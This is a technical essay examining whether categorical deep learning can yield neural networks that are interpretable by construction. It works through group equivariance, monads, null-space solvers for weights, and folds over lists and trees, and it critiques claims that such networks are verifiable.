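# Categorical deep learning and the aim of neural networks that are interpretable by construction

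## What categorical deep learning proposes, and what "interpretable by construction" requires

Categorical deep learning is a research programme that uses category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how things compose, to specify the layout of neural networks. At present, practitioners mostly arrive at layouts by trial and error. *Towards a Categorical Foundation of Deep Learning*, a survey thesis (Crescenzi, 2024), likens the field to alchemy because minor design changes have large effects on performance and often nobody can explain a network's inner workings in advance. *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (Gavranović, Lessard and colleagues, 2024), proposes to derive the layout from an algebraic structure that the designer states in advance. The programme's proponents expect this to make engineering tidier, and they think it also leads to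 AI whose reasoning people can verify. Whether it does depends first on what people can learn about a trained network from its layout.

### Architecture, weights and the learned function

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a long sequence of simple operations. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. Its architecture, which stays fixed during training, specifies which operations the network performs, in what order, and where it reuses the same weight. The architecture and trained weights together determine the learned function, which is the trained network's input-output behaviour.

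A single unit shows the difference. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, multiplies each by 10, adds the results and a constant, and maps the total to between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). If the constant is −15, the output is close to 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the unit computes logical AND. If the constant is −5, the output is close to 1 when at least one input is 1, so the unit computes OR. The formulas come from *Categorical Construction of Logically Verifiable Neural Architectures* (Nye, 2025), with one setting filled in. The wiring is the same in both cases, so a person who knew only the wiring could not tell which function the unit computes.

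*Geometric Deep Learning* (Bronstein, Bruna and colleagues, 2021) treats an architecture as a class of functions from which the weights pick one. It cites a classical result that a network with just one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, if the layer is wide enough. An architecture therefore rules out less as units are added, and with enough of them it rules out almost nothing, so everything of interest is in the weights. In an April 2024 talk, *Categorical Deep Learning*, Gavranović put the language model GPT-4 at 1.73 trillion weights, over 700 gigabytes of numbers, and called it "completely inscrutable".

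### Geometric deep learning and its two limits

Designers can choose architectures that rule out more, and geometric deep learning does this with symmetries. Bronstein and colleagues modelled the programme on Felix Klein's nineteenth-century reorganisation of geometry around the transformations that leave figures unchanged. The standard example is convolution, the main operation in most image-recognition networks. A linear layer that maps a row of n pixels to another row of n numbers generally has n² weights, one for each pair of positions. Suppose the row closes into a ring, so that shifts wrap round, and the designer requires the layer to be equivariant, meaning that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. (If the output does not change at all, the layer is invariant.) Each weight can then depend only on the offset between the two positions, which leaves n free weights,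 or three if each output depends only on a pixel and its immediate neighbours. The linear layers that meet this requirement are exactly the convolutions. Equivariance is guaranteed by construction because it holds for every value of the free weights, before and after training.

Gavranović and colleagues find two limits in this approach. One is that it covers only invertible operations. Symmetries form a group, so each one has an inverse. A shift to the left, for example, undoes a shift to the right. Much of what computers do has no inverse. A route-finding algorithm that keeps only the shortest of several paths cannot recover the others. In the talk, Gavranović called this restriction the "major flaw" of geometric deep learning and listed what it excludes, including recursion, the aggregation step of dynamic programming, and programs that read from or write to an external memory.

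The other limit concerns scale. Geometric deep learning typically derives one linear layer at a time. Designers then place nonlinear functions, such as the sigmoid above, between the layers. They usually can't use the theory to choose these functions, although the choice often matters a good deal.

### One theory for constraints and implementations

The position paper argues that people describe neural networks in two separate ways. Working top-down, they state constraints that a network should satisfy. Working bottom-up, they write the sequence of numerical operations that a library such as PyTorch or JAX will run. It can be hard to get from a constraint to code that satisfies it, and harder still to infer from code which constraints it satisfies. Gavranović and colleagues hold that a single mathematical theory should connect the two descriptions, that it must generalise both group theory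 and functional programming, and that category theory is the natural candidate.

A category consists of objects and arrows (also called morphisms) between them. For example, towns can be objects and journeys between them arrows. When one arrow ends where another begins, the two compose into a single arrow, so a journey from Leeds to York followed by one from York to Hull is a journey from Leeds to Hull. Every object also has an identity arrow that does nothing, which in this example is staying put. A functor is a map from one category to another that preserves composition and identities. Travel time is a functor because it maps each journey to a number of minutes, with staying put mapped to zero and a two-leg journey mapped to the sum of the times for its legs. Ticket prices don't preserve composition if a through ticket costs less than separate tickets for the two legs.

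For neural networks, the objects are kinds of data, the arrows are functions with adjustable parameters, and composing arrows means stacking layers. Functors link the specification to the code. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (Tull, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) describes a model as a functor from an abstract diagram of boxes and wires to the concrete functions that fill the boxes. The same diagram can be filled in several ways. *Weaves, Wires, and Morphisms* (2026) lists a pure mathematical function, a probabilistic process, a graph to manipulate and a set of instructions for a machine.

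The position paper's own tool is the monad, a way to specify a type of algebraic structure, such as a group of symmetries. The paper uses monads to recover the constraints of geometric deep learning, then extends the method to lists, trees and automata, whose operations need no inverses, and to recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time with the same weights. Engineers already had most of the designs it derives this way.

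The authors end by discussing safety. They hope the framework will eventually let people specify "the kinds of arguments the neural networks can use to come to their conclusions". They believe this is the right path to AI compliance and safety, and to "not merely explainable, but verifiable AI". They also hypothesise networks that learn verifiably correct logical argument or code. Symbolica, the company where Gavranović and Lessard worked, described the world model inside its systems as "explainable and verifiable" without hedging, in a passage quoted in the forum post *Any thoughts on Symbolica?*.

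In support, the paper offers a precedent from geometric deep learning. A designer can make a network invariant to a protected attribute such as race, and the network then cannot use that attribute in its internal representation of a person. Gavranović and colleagues say that this only partly addresses unfairness. Invariance guarantees that the output does not depend on the attribute, but it does not specify the argument by which the network gets from the permitted information to its answer. Gavranović and colleagues hope to specify that argument one day.

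### Explaining a black box, or doing without one

The phrase "interpretable by construction" belongs to an older dispute. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguished two approaches that people often conflate. The first starts with a black box, a function that is too complicated for anyone to comprehend or that its owner keeps secret, and explains it by fitting a second, simpler model that imitates it. The second uses a model that people can understand in the first place.

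Rudin argues against the first course that an explanation matching the black box everywhere would make the black box superfluous, so any explanation worth having alongside it must be wrong somewhere. Even where the two make the same predictions, they may reach them in different ways. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history but do not explicitly use race. Because both correlate with race in the data, an imitating model could reproduce the predictions fairly well with a rule about race, and a judge who read that rule would wrongly conclude that the original model used race explicitly.

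Rudin compares COMPAS, a proprietary score widely used in US courts, with an interpretable alternative. COMPAS draws on more than 130 factors. The alternative is a list of three rules that an algorithm called CORELS produced from Florida data. The list predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. COMPAS and the list have similar rates of true and false positives on data from Broward County. This is good evidence that a black box can be unnecessary when the data are a table of meaningful features. It is weaker evidence about images, where Rudin grants that interpretability is much harder to define.

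Rudin defines an interpretable model broadly, as one whose form is constrained so that it is useful to someone or obeys structural knowledge of the domain. A convolutional network arguably qualifies. But Rudin also describes a spectrum, from models whose variables people understand jointly to lightly constrained models, such as one whose output must increase whenever a certain input increases. Equivariance is a light constraint, so an equivariant network can meet Rudin's definition even if nobody understands what it does.

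### Four things "transparent" can mean

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, warned that "interpretability" covers several ideas, and divided transparency into three questions: whether a person can step through the whole model, whether each part has an intuitive explanation, and whether the training algorithm is well understood. This division is still current, though some of its terms have changed meaning. Lipton called the third kind algorithmic transparency, but *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses that term to mean that the calculation from input to output is open to scrutiny. Judging an algebraic construction requires a somewhat different division, into known wiring, a guaranteed property, parts with known meaning, and a checkable account of the whole behaviour.

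Known wiring is the easiest requirement to meet, since anyone with the source code has it. Tull and colleagues can draw a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, as an exact diagram, but they point out that its internal components typically have no prior interpretation. So far, a category-theoretic description of a network gives only its wiring, though it does so very precisely.

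A guaranteed property is a statement about behaviour that holds for all weights. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) gives a minimal example of invariance: f(z) = |z| does not change when z becomes −z. The same is true of z², cos z, and every other function of the form h(|z|). Knowing the invariance halves the work of describing f, since the values for positive z determine those for negative z, but h can still be any function.

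Parts have known meaning when a person can say what each one stands for, as with a decision tree node labelled "diastolic blood pressure over 150". These meanings can mislead. Lipton notes that in a linear model, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age or immunodeficiency. In deep networks, researchers must first work out which parts to label. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* that nothing guarantees that an architecture's divisions, such as layers, match intelligible units of computation, because researchers have found mechanisms that run across several layers. If so, deriving the layers from algebra does not by itself make them the right parts to label.

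Researchers disagree about how hard ordinary neural networks are to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the AI company Goodfire, Cammarata contends that most of their neurons are legible. Researchers once found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. After architectural changes designed to help deep layers learn, with the same model size and training data, Cammarata counts 99 to 100 per cent of the layer's neurons as easily interpretable. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center puts the understood share of top models' inner workings below 0.01 per cent. These figures are so far apart that the two sides can hardly mean the same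 thing by understanding. But if Cammarata is right even about single neurons, architecture does affect legibility, and these changes improved it without any algebra.

A checkable account of the whole is the most demanding of the four. Gauderis and colleagues set two conditions for it. First, an interpretation labels both the parts of the model's diagram and the behaviour those parts implement, and the two sets of labels must agree. Second, someone given only the explanation of a part must be able to rebuild the function it computes, to within a stated tolerance. This second condition rules out labels such as "a mathematical function", which is correct for every part but useless. The CORELS rule list easily meets both conditions because the explanation and the model are the same three lines.

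In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) propose a definition of interpretability that would bring guarantees and understanding together. They hypothesise that four symmetries suffice to characterise interpretable models, and that designers can build these symmetries in and test for them. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) objects that the proposal does not make clear how a broken symmetry leads to an actual failure of an interpretability method, and that people who look only for structure with human-friendly symmetries may overlook other structure that affects behaviour. Shift equivariance is not one of the four symmetries, so even under this definition a convolutional network would not count as interpretable merely because it is shift-equivariant.

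### From algebra to a safety claim

Between an algebraic structure on paper and the statement that a deployed system is safe there are at least seven steps.

1. The designer chooses a structure, and it has to be true of the task. A digit classifier that ignores rotation cannot tell a 6 from a 9.
2. Someone solves the resulting equations for the weights. Software exists for reorderings of a set and for rigid motions in space. In other areas, Gavranović and colleagues observe, success is hard to repeat where nobody knows how to solve the constraints.
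3. Layers, nonlinear functions and shared weights have to combine into a whole network that still has the property.
4. Training has to find weights that perform well inside the constraint, or users will prefer an unconstrained network.
5. The program that actually runs, with its rounding and approximations, has to keep the guarantee that the theorem gives to the ideal one.
6. Somebody has to find out what the network learned in the freedom that the constraint left open.
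7. What is guaranteed, together with what people have read from the weights, has to bear on the harm in question.

Nye's paper on logical networks, a direct extension of the programme, claims more than these steps support. It promises architectures in which violations of logic are mathematically impossible. The construction replaces AND, OR and NOT with smooth functions like the unit described earlier, and a number β sets how sharply they switch. For inputs of exactly 0 or 1, the error of a single AND is at most 1/(1 + e^(β/2)), which is about 0.27 at β = 2 and 0.007 at β = 10. It vanishes only as β goes to infinity. Raising β also raises Nye's upper bound on how steeply the output of a network with d layers can change, which is (β√2/4)^d. For β = 10 and ten layers, the bound is roughly 300,000, and Nye warns that steep gradients may make the computation unstable.

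The laws of logic become equations between weights. For example, AND gives the same result whichever order its inputs come in, and this requires two weights to be equal. The guarantee covers only weights that satisfy all these equations, so training has to keep the weights within that set. Practical use would need specialised optimisation methods, which Nye leaves to future research. This puts steps 4 and 5, training and the running program, in doubt. The last step would stay open even if Nye's construction worked perfectly, because a network that never breaks a rule of propositional logic can still reason validly from a false premise to a harmful conclusion.

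## Writing a symmetry as a monad and solving it for a layer's weights

Stating a structure and solving for the weights is easiest to follow when the structure is a symmetry, because the equations are linear and small cases can be solved by hand. Gavranović and colleagues use a two-pixel image in an appendix to show how a monad leads to shared weights. A layer maps the pixels, x₁ and x₂, to two new numbers. The designer wants the layer to treat both positions alike, so that swapping the inputs swaps the outputs.

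### From a group to a monad

The designer starts by choosing a group. This is a collection of transformations that includes one that does nothing, written e, and an inverse for every member, and in which doing one member after another always gives a member. Here the group G has two members, e and the swap s. Swapping twice restores the original order, so ss = e. (In general, gh means "do h, then g".)

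So far G is only a multiplication table. The group action monad, written G × −, connects it to data. The dash is a slot for a set X, and filling it gives the set of all pairs (g, x), with g from G and x from X. The pair (s, (2, 5)) can be read as an instruction to swap (2, 5) that has not yet been carried out. A function f from X to Y becomes a function on pairs that turns (g, x) into (g, f(x)). This preserves composition and identities, so G × − is a functor. It is an endofunctor because it goes from the category of sets to itself.

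A monad is an endofunctor M with two maps, defined uniformly for every set X: a unit from X to M(X) and a multiplication from M(M(X)) to M(X). For G × −, the unit attaches the empty instruction, x ↦ (e, x), and the multiplication merges two nested instructions, (g, (h, x)) ↦ (gh, x). For example, the multiplication sends (s, (s, (2, 5))) to (e, (2, 5)).

A monad must also satisfy two laws. Attaching an empty instruction and then merging must change nothing, and three nested instructions must merge to the same result whichever two merge first. For G × −, both laws follow from the group axioms eg = ge = g and (gh)k = g(hk).

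### Algebras and the commuting square

An algebra for the monad consists of a set A and a map a from M(A) to A that carries out the instructions. For G × −, the map takes an instruction g and a piece of data x and returns the transformed data, usually written g·x. It must satisfy e·x = x and g·(h·x) = (gh)·x. Such a map is usually called a group action.

One monad has many algebras. The swap s can exchange two numbers, so that s·(2, 5) = (5, 2), reverse the sign of a single number, or leave everything unchanged, which is the trivial action. It cannot double a number, because applying s twice would then multiply the number by four, while ss = e means that applying s twice must change nothing. The designer picks an algebra for the layer's input and one for its output, which may be different.

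The layer itself is a function f from the input set A to the output set B. It is an algebra homomorphism if both routes through this square give the same result:

```
  G × A  ─── G × f ───▶  G × B
    │                      │
    a                      b
    ▼                      ▼
    A  ──────── f ──────▶  B
```

Both paths through the square start at the top left with a pair (g, x). Going down and then right transforms the input and then applies the layer, which gives f(g·x). Going right and then down applies the layer and then transforms the output, which gives g·f(x). The square commutes when f(g·x) = g·f(x) for every g and x, which means that the layer is equivariant.

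### Two pixels in full

A linear layer on two pixels has four weights. If the rows of its weight matrix are (p, q) and (r, t), the outputs are px₁ + qx₂ and rx₁ + tx₂. The do-nothing member e imposes no condition, so only s needs checking.

- Swapping first and then applying the layer gives (px₂ + qx₁, rx₂ + tx₁).
- Applying the layer first and then swapping gives (rx₁ + tx₂, px₁ + qx₂).

These must agree for every x₁ and x₂. Matching the coefficients in the first output gives q = r and p = t, and the second output gives the same two equations. The layer therefore has two free weights instead of four, and its rows are (a, b) and (b, a), where a = p = t and b = q = r.

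With a = 3 and b = 1, the input (2, 5) gives (3·2 + 1·5, 1·2 + 3·5) = (11, 17). The swapped input (5, 2) gives the swapped output (17, 11), as equivariance requires. A matrix with rows (3, 1) and (0, 2) is not equivariant. It maps (2, 5) to (11, 10), so it would have to map (5, 2) to (10, 11), but it gives (17, 4).

A person can understand this layer completely, mainly because it has only two weights. It multiplies the sum of the pixels by a + b and their difference by a − b. In the example, the sum goes from 7 to 28 and the difference from −3 to −6.

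### Invariance, and a slip in the published example

Suppose the designer chooses the trivial action for the output, so that swapping the inputs should leave both outputs unchanged. The square then requires f(s·x) = f(x) for every x, that is, px₂ + qx₁ = px₁ + qx₂ and rx₂ + tx₁ = rx₁ + tx₂, so p = q and r = t. The rows of the weight matrix are therefore (p, p) and (r, r), and the outputs are p(x₁ + x₂) and r(x₁ + x₂).

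Gavranović and colleagues derive the same condition, with w₁ and w₃ for the two surviving weights. They then remark that both outputs will be the same, so a single dot product with (w₁, w₃) could replace the layer. That does not follow from their equation, which gives w₁(x₁ + x₂) and w₃(x₁ + x₂). These generally differ when w₁ and w₃ do. They probably switched conventions, since the derivation treats the input as a row vector to the left of the matrix, while the remark holds if the input is a column vector to the right. In that case both outputs are w₁x₁ + w₃x₂, but the layer is no longer invariant to swapping the inputs. For example, with w₁ = 3 and w₃ = 1, it gives 11 for (2, 5) and 17 for (5, 2).

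A linear layer that is invariant to reordering keeps only the sum of its inputs and rescales it. This discards more than the designer intended. The layer gives the same output for (2, 5) and (5, 2), as it should, but also for (3, 4), which is not a reordering of either.

The choice of output action therefore determines what information the layer passes from its input to its output. The table adds the sign-reversing action from above and uses a = 3 and b = 1 throughout.

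| What the swap does to the output | Rows that satisfy the square | Output for (2, 5) | Output for (5, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| exchanges the two numbers | (a, b) and (b, a) | (11, 17) | (17, 11) |
| leaves both numbers alone | (a, a) and (b, b) | (21, 7) | (21, 7) |
| reverses the sign of a single number | (a, −a) | −9 | 9 |

### From two pixels to convolution

With three pixels on a ring, the group consists of shifts by zero, one or two places. Matching coefficients as before gives a matrix with rows (a, b, c), (c, a, b) and (b, c, a). Each row is the one above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping round to the front. This matrix is circulant, and multiplying by it is convolution.

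A 28 by 28 image has 784 pixels, so an unconstrained linear layer from one such image to another has 784² = 614,656 weights. If the group consists of all horizontal and vertical shifts, with pixels that leave one side re-entering on the opposite side, then each weight depends only on the offset between two pixels, as on the ring. There are 28 × 28 offsets, so the layer has 784 free weights.

Most convolutional networks use far fewer weights, often the nine in a 3 by 3 filter. Finzi, Welling and Wilson (2021), in *A Practical Method for Constructing Equivariant Multilayer Perceptrons for Arbitrary Matrix Groups*, point out that this restriction to near neighbours does not follow from equivariance. The designer adds it as a separate assumption about images. The algebra also does not determine the values of the 784 remaining weights. They form a template the size of the image, which the layer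 applies at every position, and any template makes the square commute.

Real images also do not wrap round. Shifting a photograph to the left moves part of it out of the frame, so the shift is not a transformation of the set of photographs, and G × − needs every g to act on every input. Engineers usually pad the border with zeros, but *Theory for groupoid equivariant neural networks* (Ibort, Jiménez-Vázquez and Pérez-Pardo, 2026) notes that convolutions can then detect absolute position from the border. The paper replaces the group with a groupoid, a category in which every arrow has an inverse but connects only particular points, so a shift can be available in the middle of an image and unavailable at its edge. On a rectangle, the construction separates interior, edge and corner pixels and derives different weights for each. A single layer is then exactly equivariant wherever the motion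 stays inside the image. As layers are added, the region of exact equivariance shrinks inwards from the boundary, except for motions that map the whole rectangle to itself.

### Graphs as the permutation case

A graph consists of nodes and links between them, such as atoms and chemical bonds. A computer has to number the nodes, but the numbering is arbitrary, so a network's answer for a node should not depend on it. The relevant symmetry group is Σₙ, which consists of all n! ways to reorder n nodes.

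Without links, the input is one number per node. A reordering can move any diagonal entry of the weight matrix to any other diagonal position, and any off-diagonal entry to any other off-diagonal position, so all the diagonal weights must be equal, and so must all the off-diagonal weights. This leaves two free weights, however large n is. For n = 2 they are the a and b of the two-pixel layer, because reordering two items means swapping them.

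Gavranović and colleagues write the square for graphs with links. The input is a list X of n node values and an n by n table A whose entries record the links between pairs of nodes. A permutation matrix P reorders the nodes by sending (X, A) to (PX, PAPᵀ), which rearranges the list and both the rows and columns of the table. The output is a new list of node values, which P reorders in the same way as X, so the square becomes f(PX, PAPᵀ) = P f(X, A).

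*A Diagrammatic Approach to Improve Computational Efficiency in Group Equivariant Neural Networks* (Pearce-Crump and Knottenbelt, 2024) describes a way to count the free weights in a linear layer that satisfies this constraint. For the part of the layer that maps A to node values, one dot stands for the output node and two stand for the row and column of A, and lines join the dots that must refer to the same node. There are five ways to join the dots, counting the one with no lines, and each gives one free weight. For output node i, the five weights multiply the diagonal entry for i and the totals of row i, column i, the diagonal, and the whole table. With the two weights for the node values, the layer has seven free weights for any graph of three or more nodes, while an unconstrained linear layer for ten nodes would have 1,100.

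A person can state what each of these seven weights means, and that meaning follows directly from the algebra. This is more than convolution offers, but the result applies only to a single linear layer whose inputs already have a meaning.

The seven do not include the central operation of most graph networks, which multiplies A by X so that each node receives the sum of its neighbours' values. For example, three nodes in a row, 1–2–3, with values (2, 5, 4) give (5, 6, 5). Swapping the labels of the first two nodes swaps their outputs in the same way, giving (6, 5, 5), so the square commutes. In general, (PAPᵀ)(PX) = P(AX). But this operation multiplies two parts of the input together, so it isn't linear in the whole input, and solving for linear layers will not find it. Engineers still have to propose such a graph layer and check that it makes the square commute.

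### Solving the constraint without a formula

For less familiar groups, designers can hand the problem to a computer. Suppose that g acts on the input through a matrix ρ_in(g) and on the output through a matrix ρ_out(g). The square then requires ρ_out(g) W = W ρ_in(g) for every g. This is a set of linear equations in the entries of W. As *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (2025) sets out, W is equivariant exactly when its entries, written as one long list, lie in the null space of a certain matrix for every g. (The null space of a matrix is the set of lists that it sends to zero.)

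A group can have a vast or infinite number of members, but it is enough to check the equation for a few generators, from which the whole group can be built. This works because if W satisfies the equation for g and for h, it also satisfies it for gh and for the inverses of g and h. Finzi and colleagues prove that M + D equations suffice, one for each of M discrete generators and one for each of the D independent directions in which a continuous group can vary (a finite group has none). A single generator produces all shifts of a ring, and two produce all n! permutations of n items. Six quarter turns, one for each face, generate the more than 4 × 10¹⁹ transformations of Rubik's cube.

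Their procedure has four stages.

1. Write the equation for each generator as a matrix acting on the list of weights.
2. Stack these matrices into one matrix C, so that the whole constraint reads Cv = 0, where v is the list of weights.
3. Compute a basis for the null space of C with a singular value decomposition, a standard factorisation that separates the directions a matrix sends to zero from the rest. The basis vectors become the columns of a matrix Q.
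4. Set v = Qβ and train the coefficients β, which are free.

For two pixels, v = (p, q, r, t), and the generator s gives the equations t − p = 0 and r − q = 0, each twice with opposite signs. The null space has two dimensions, with basis vectors (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0), whose coefficients are a and b up to scale. A linear layer on the cube's 48 movable stickers has 2,304 weights, and the constraint leaves six free. Given the right generators, the same procedure also recovers convolutions and the permutation layers above.

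The meaning of the coefficients is less clear, because a null space has many bases and the numerical method can return any of them. Rotating the columns of Q gives different coefficients for the same layer. In the two-pixel case, the computer might return the sum and the difference, or some less natural mixture of them. Finzi and colleagues found that their bases for rotations in three dimensions do not separate into patterns of zeros and ones, whereas those for permutations do. A solver therefore guarantees that the layer respects the symmetry, but it does not provide a labelled set of parts.

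### Where solving becomes the bottleneck

The computation required by the direct method grows as (M + D)m³, where m is the number of entries in W. Finzi and colleagues consider the method too computationally demanding above about 5,000 entries, roughly the number in a layer with 70 inputs and 70 outputs. The weight matrix for the 28 by 28 image has more than a hundred times that many.

They therefore also give an iterative method that never writes C out. It starts with a matrix Q of random columns and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the size of CQ. The part of each column that lies in the null space of C does not change, while the rest shrinks exponentially. Across a range of groups, 300 iterations reached the limits of floating-point precision. The method can still run out of memory. For maps on the cube with 48⁴ (about 5.3 million) entries, the solver could look for only 20 independent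 solutions before it filled the graphics card, which is too few because the next smaller case already has 22. The layer is still guaranteed to be equivariant, because every combination of the solutions found is equivariant, but the missing solutions make it less expressive than the symmetry allows.

Researchers are still working on better solutions even for well-studied groups. Garbarz (2026), in *Bases of Steerable Kernels for Equivariant CNNs*, gives ready-made bases for several groups, from rotations of the plane to the Lorentz group of special relativity. The method solves a simpler invariance condition at one point and uses the symmetry to carry the solution to other points. *Efficient construction and explicit dimensionality of Lie group-equivariant and permutation-invariant spaces* (2026) speeds up the computation for layers that respect both rotations in space and permutations, as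 models of atoms often must. Ibort and colleagues compute their null spaces once, before training, and store them. When a basis is infinite, designers have to truncate it, which typically makes equivariance approximate (*On the Equivariant Learning of the Q-tensor Order Parameter*, 2026).

Computing a basis in advance is sometimes impractical. *Conditional Clifford-Steerable CNNs for PDE Modeling* (2025) considers filters that change with an additional input. A designer would have to solve the constraint again for each value of that input, which the paper calls practically infeasible. The paper instead generates the filters with a function that itself satisfies the constraint.

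*Matrix-Free Least Squares Solvers* (2025) avoids the basis in a different way, by training an ordinary network and projecting its weight updates to keep the difference between f(Rx) and R f(x) small, where R is a rotation. Training measures that difference on batches of examples, so the error is small on the data tested, but equivariance is no longer guaranteed for every setting of the weights. *Recurrent Equivariant Constraint Modulation* (2026) deliberately gives up the guarantee by adding an adjustable amount of an unconstrained layer to an equivariant one.

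These limits apply to categorical deep learning as much as to its predecessor. A designer can write a square in one line, but must then solve it to get a layer, and the monad does not supply the solution. In every example above, solving the square is ordinary linear algebra, and the work would be the same if the designer had started with f(g·x) = g·f(x).

### What the monad language adds for groups

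For groups, writing the symmetry as a monad adds no new layers. Gavranović and colleagues put their graph and sphere examples in an appendix because earlier papers had already covered them in detail. The categorical fact behind the method is older than those papers. *Duality for Convexity* (2009) lists as a routine example that the algebras of M × − are the actions of M, where M is a monoid (like a group, but inverses aren't required). *Notes on Category Theory with examples from basic mathematics* (2019) states that the homomorphisms between such algebras are "precisely the equivariant maps".

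Parts of category theory other than monads have produced something new for groups. In *Categorification of Group Equivariant Neural Networks*, Pearce-Crump (2023) treats the diagrams of joined dots as the arrows of a category, with a functor from diagrams to weight matrices, and insists that this does more than restate known results in another language. The later paper with Knottenbelt supports that claim. If the input has k indices and the output has l, each running from 1 to n, multiplying by the weight matrix directly takes on the order of nˡ⁺ᵏ steps. Pearce-Crump and Knottenbelt break each diagram into simpler ones and multiply in stages, which is exponentially faster for four families of groups. The layer computes the same function as before, so the gain is only in speed.

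The case for using a monad is that other monads can replace G × − in the square. The unit uses e and the multiplication uses the product gh, but neither these maps nor the laws require inverses. *Actegories for the Working Amthematician* (2022) gives the same construction for any monoid, with the same two laws for an action, so it also covers operations that can't be undone. *Learning with Invariant Preferences*, a CyberCat Institute post written weeks after the preprint appeared, describes this generalisation as the paper's main point.

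Group symmetry can also be generalised without monads, by treating a group as a category with a single object whose arrows are the group's members. *Foundations of Equivariant Deep Learning* (2026) describes networks that instead use a category with several objects, whose arrows need not have inverses. The constraints on the weights must then agree with how the arrows compose, a requirement that tying weights by hand does not impose. Gavranović and colleagues note that the monad and category approaches coincide for monoids.

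## Choosing a structure that is not a symmetry

Groups exclude operations that lose information, such as keeping only the shortest of several paths, or shrinking an image by averaging neighbouring pixels, which turns both (2, 6) and (3, 5) into 4. They also exclude adding an item to a list, for a different reason. A program can take the item off again, but an inverse of "put 4 at the front" would have to work on every list, and putting 4 at the front of a list never produces [7, 1] or the empty list.

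Unlike a group, a monoid needs no inverses, but it still acts on one piece of data of one kind. Joining two subtrees into a tree takes two pieces of data, and shrinking an image changes the kind of data. Endofunctors that don't come from monoids can describe joining subtrees, and categories with several objects can describe shrinking images.

### Lists and folds

An algebra for an endofunctor F is a set X with a map from F(X) to X. Unlike a monad, F has no unit or multiplication, so the map has no laws to satisfy. F describes one step of construction, and the map carries out that step on X.

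For lists, Gavranović and colleagues use the endofunctor 1 + A × −. Here A is the set of possible items, 1 is a set with a single element, and + means "either one or the other". An algebra therefore needs a starting value r₀ in X and a rule r₁ that turns an item and an element of X into a new element of X. Lists are themselves an algebra. The starting value is the empty list, Nil, and the rule is Cons, which puts an item at the front. A homomorphism f from lists to another algebra makes this square commute:

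```
  1 + A × List(A)  ─── 1 + A × f ───▶  1 + A × X
         │                                 │
    [Nil, Cons]                        [r₀, r₁]
         ▼                                 ▼
      List(A)  ─────────── f ─────────▶    X
```

The top left corner holds either the single element of 1 or a pair (h, t) of an item and a list. Following both routes for each gives two equations:

- f(Nil) = r₀
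- f(Cons(h, t)) = r₁(h, f(t))

The second equation corresponds to the condition f(g·x) = g·f(x) for a group. Extending the list and then applying f gives the same result as applying f and then r₁. Functional programmers call such an f a fold.

Suppose that X is the set of numbers, r₀ = 0 and r₁(h, s) = h + 0.5s. The fold of [4, 2, 6] starts from the empty end of the list:

- f([]) = 0
- f([6]) = 6 + 0.5 × 0 = 6
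- f([2, 6]) = 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 5
- f([4, 2, 6]) = 4 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.5

In a sum where each item counts half as much as the one before it, order matters, so [4, 2, 6] gives 6.5 and [6, 2, 4] gives 8. If we put 10 in front of [4, 2, 6], we can compute the new total from the old one, as 10 + 0.5 × 6.5 = 13.25, without going through the old items again.

The starting value and the rule for one step determine the whole calculation. The first equation fixes f on the empty list, and the second then fixes it on lists of one item, then two, and so on for every length. There is therefore exactly one homomorphism from lists to any given algebra of this endofunctor, which is what it means to call lists initial.

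For two pixels, the designer fixed the algebras on both sides and solved for the layer, which had two free weights. For lists, fixing the algebra on the right determines f completely, so training has to adjust r₀ and r₁ instead. A fold with a trainable rule is a recurrent network. The designer has no equations to solve, because any choice of r₀ and r₁ works.

The square still rules some functions out. If f gives two lists the same value, it must also give them the same value after the same item is added to the front of both. The mean fails this test. The lists [2, 4] and [3] both have mean 3, but with 9 in front their means are 5 and 6, so no rule can compute the new mean from the new item and the old mean alone. However, a fold can carry the sum and the count, and a final step can divide the sum by the count. If X is large enough to hold the entire list, every function of lists is a fold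 followed by a final step. The structure therefore limits a network only through what the network can carry from one step to the next, and it does not make r₁ any easier to understand.

### Trees and machines

Binary trees with labels on their leaves are an algebra for A + (−)². A tree is either a leaf with a label from A or a pair of smaller trees, so a fold needs a rule r₀ for leaves and a rule r₁ for joining two results:

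- f(Leaf(a)) = r₀(a)
- f(Node(l, r)) = r₁(f(l), f(r))

If r₀ leaves labels unchanged and r₁ averages its two inputs, the leaves 4, 2, 6 give 4.5 when grouped as ((4, 2), 6) and 4 when grouped as (4, (2, 6)). This dependence on grouping suits data such as parsed sentences, where the grouping affects the meaning. Small changes to the endofunctor give other trees. For example, 1 + A × (−)² puts the labels on the branching points, and A + List(−) allows any number of branches. Gavranović and colleagues credit Olah with first conjecturing these links between data types and networks, in 2015.

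A fold stops when it reaches the end of its data, but a server or controller has to keep responding to new inputs. For such systems, the structure map goes from X to F(X) instead of from F(X) to X, and X with this map is called a coalgebra. The position paper's example is the Mealy machine, an automaton that takes an input, produces an output and moves to a new state. Its endofunctor sends a set of states X to the set of functions from inputs to pairs of an output and a state in X.

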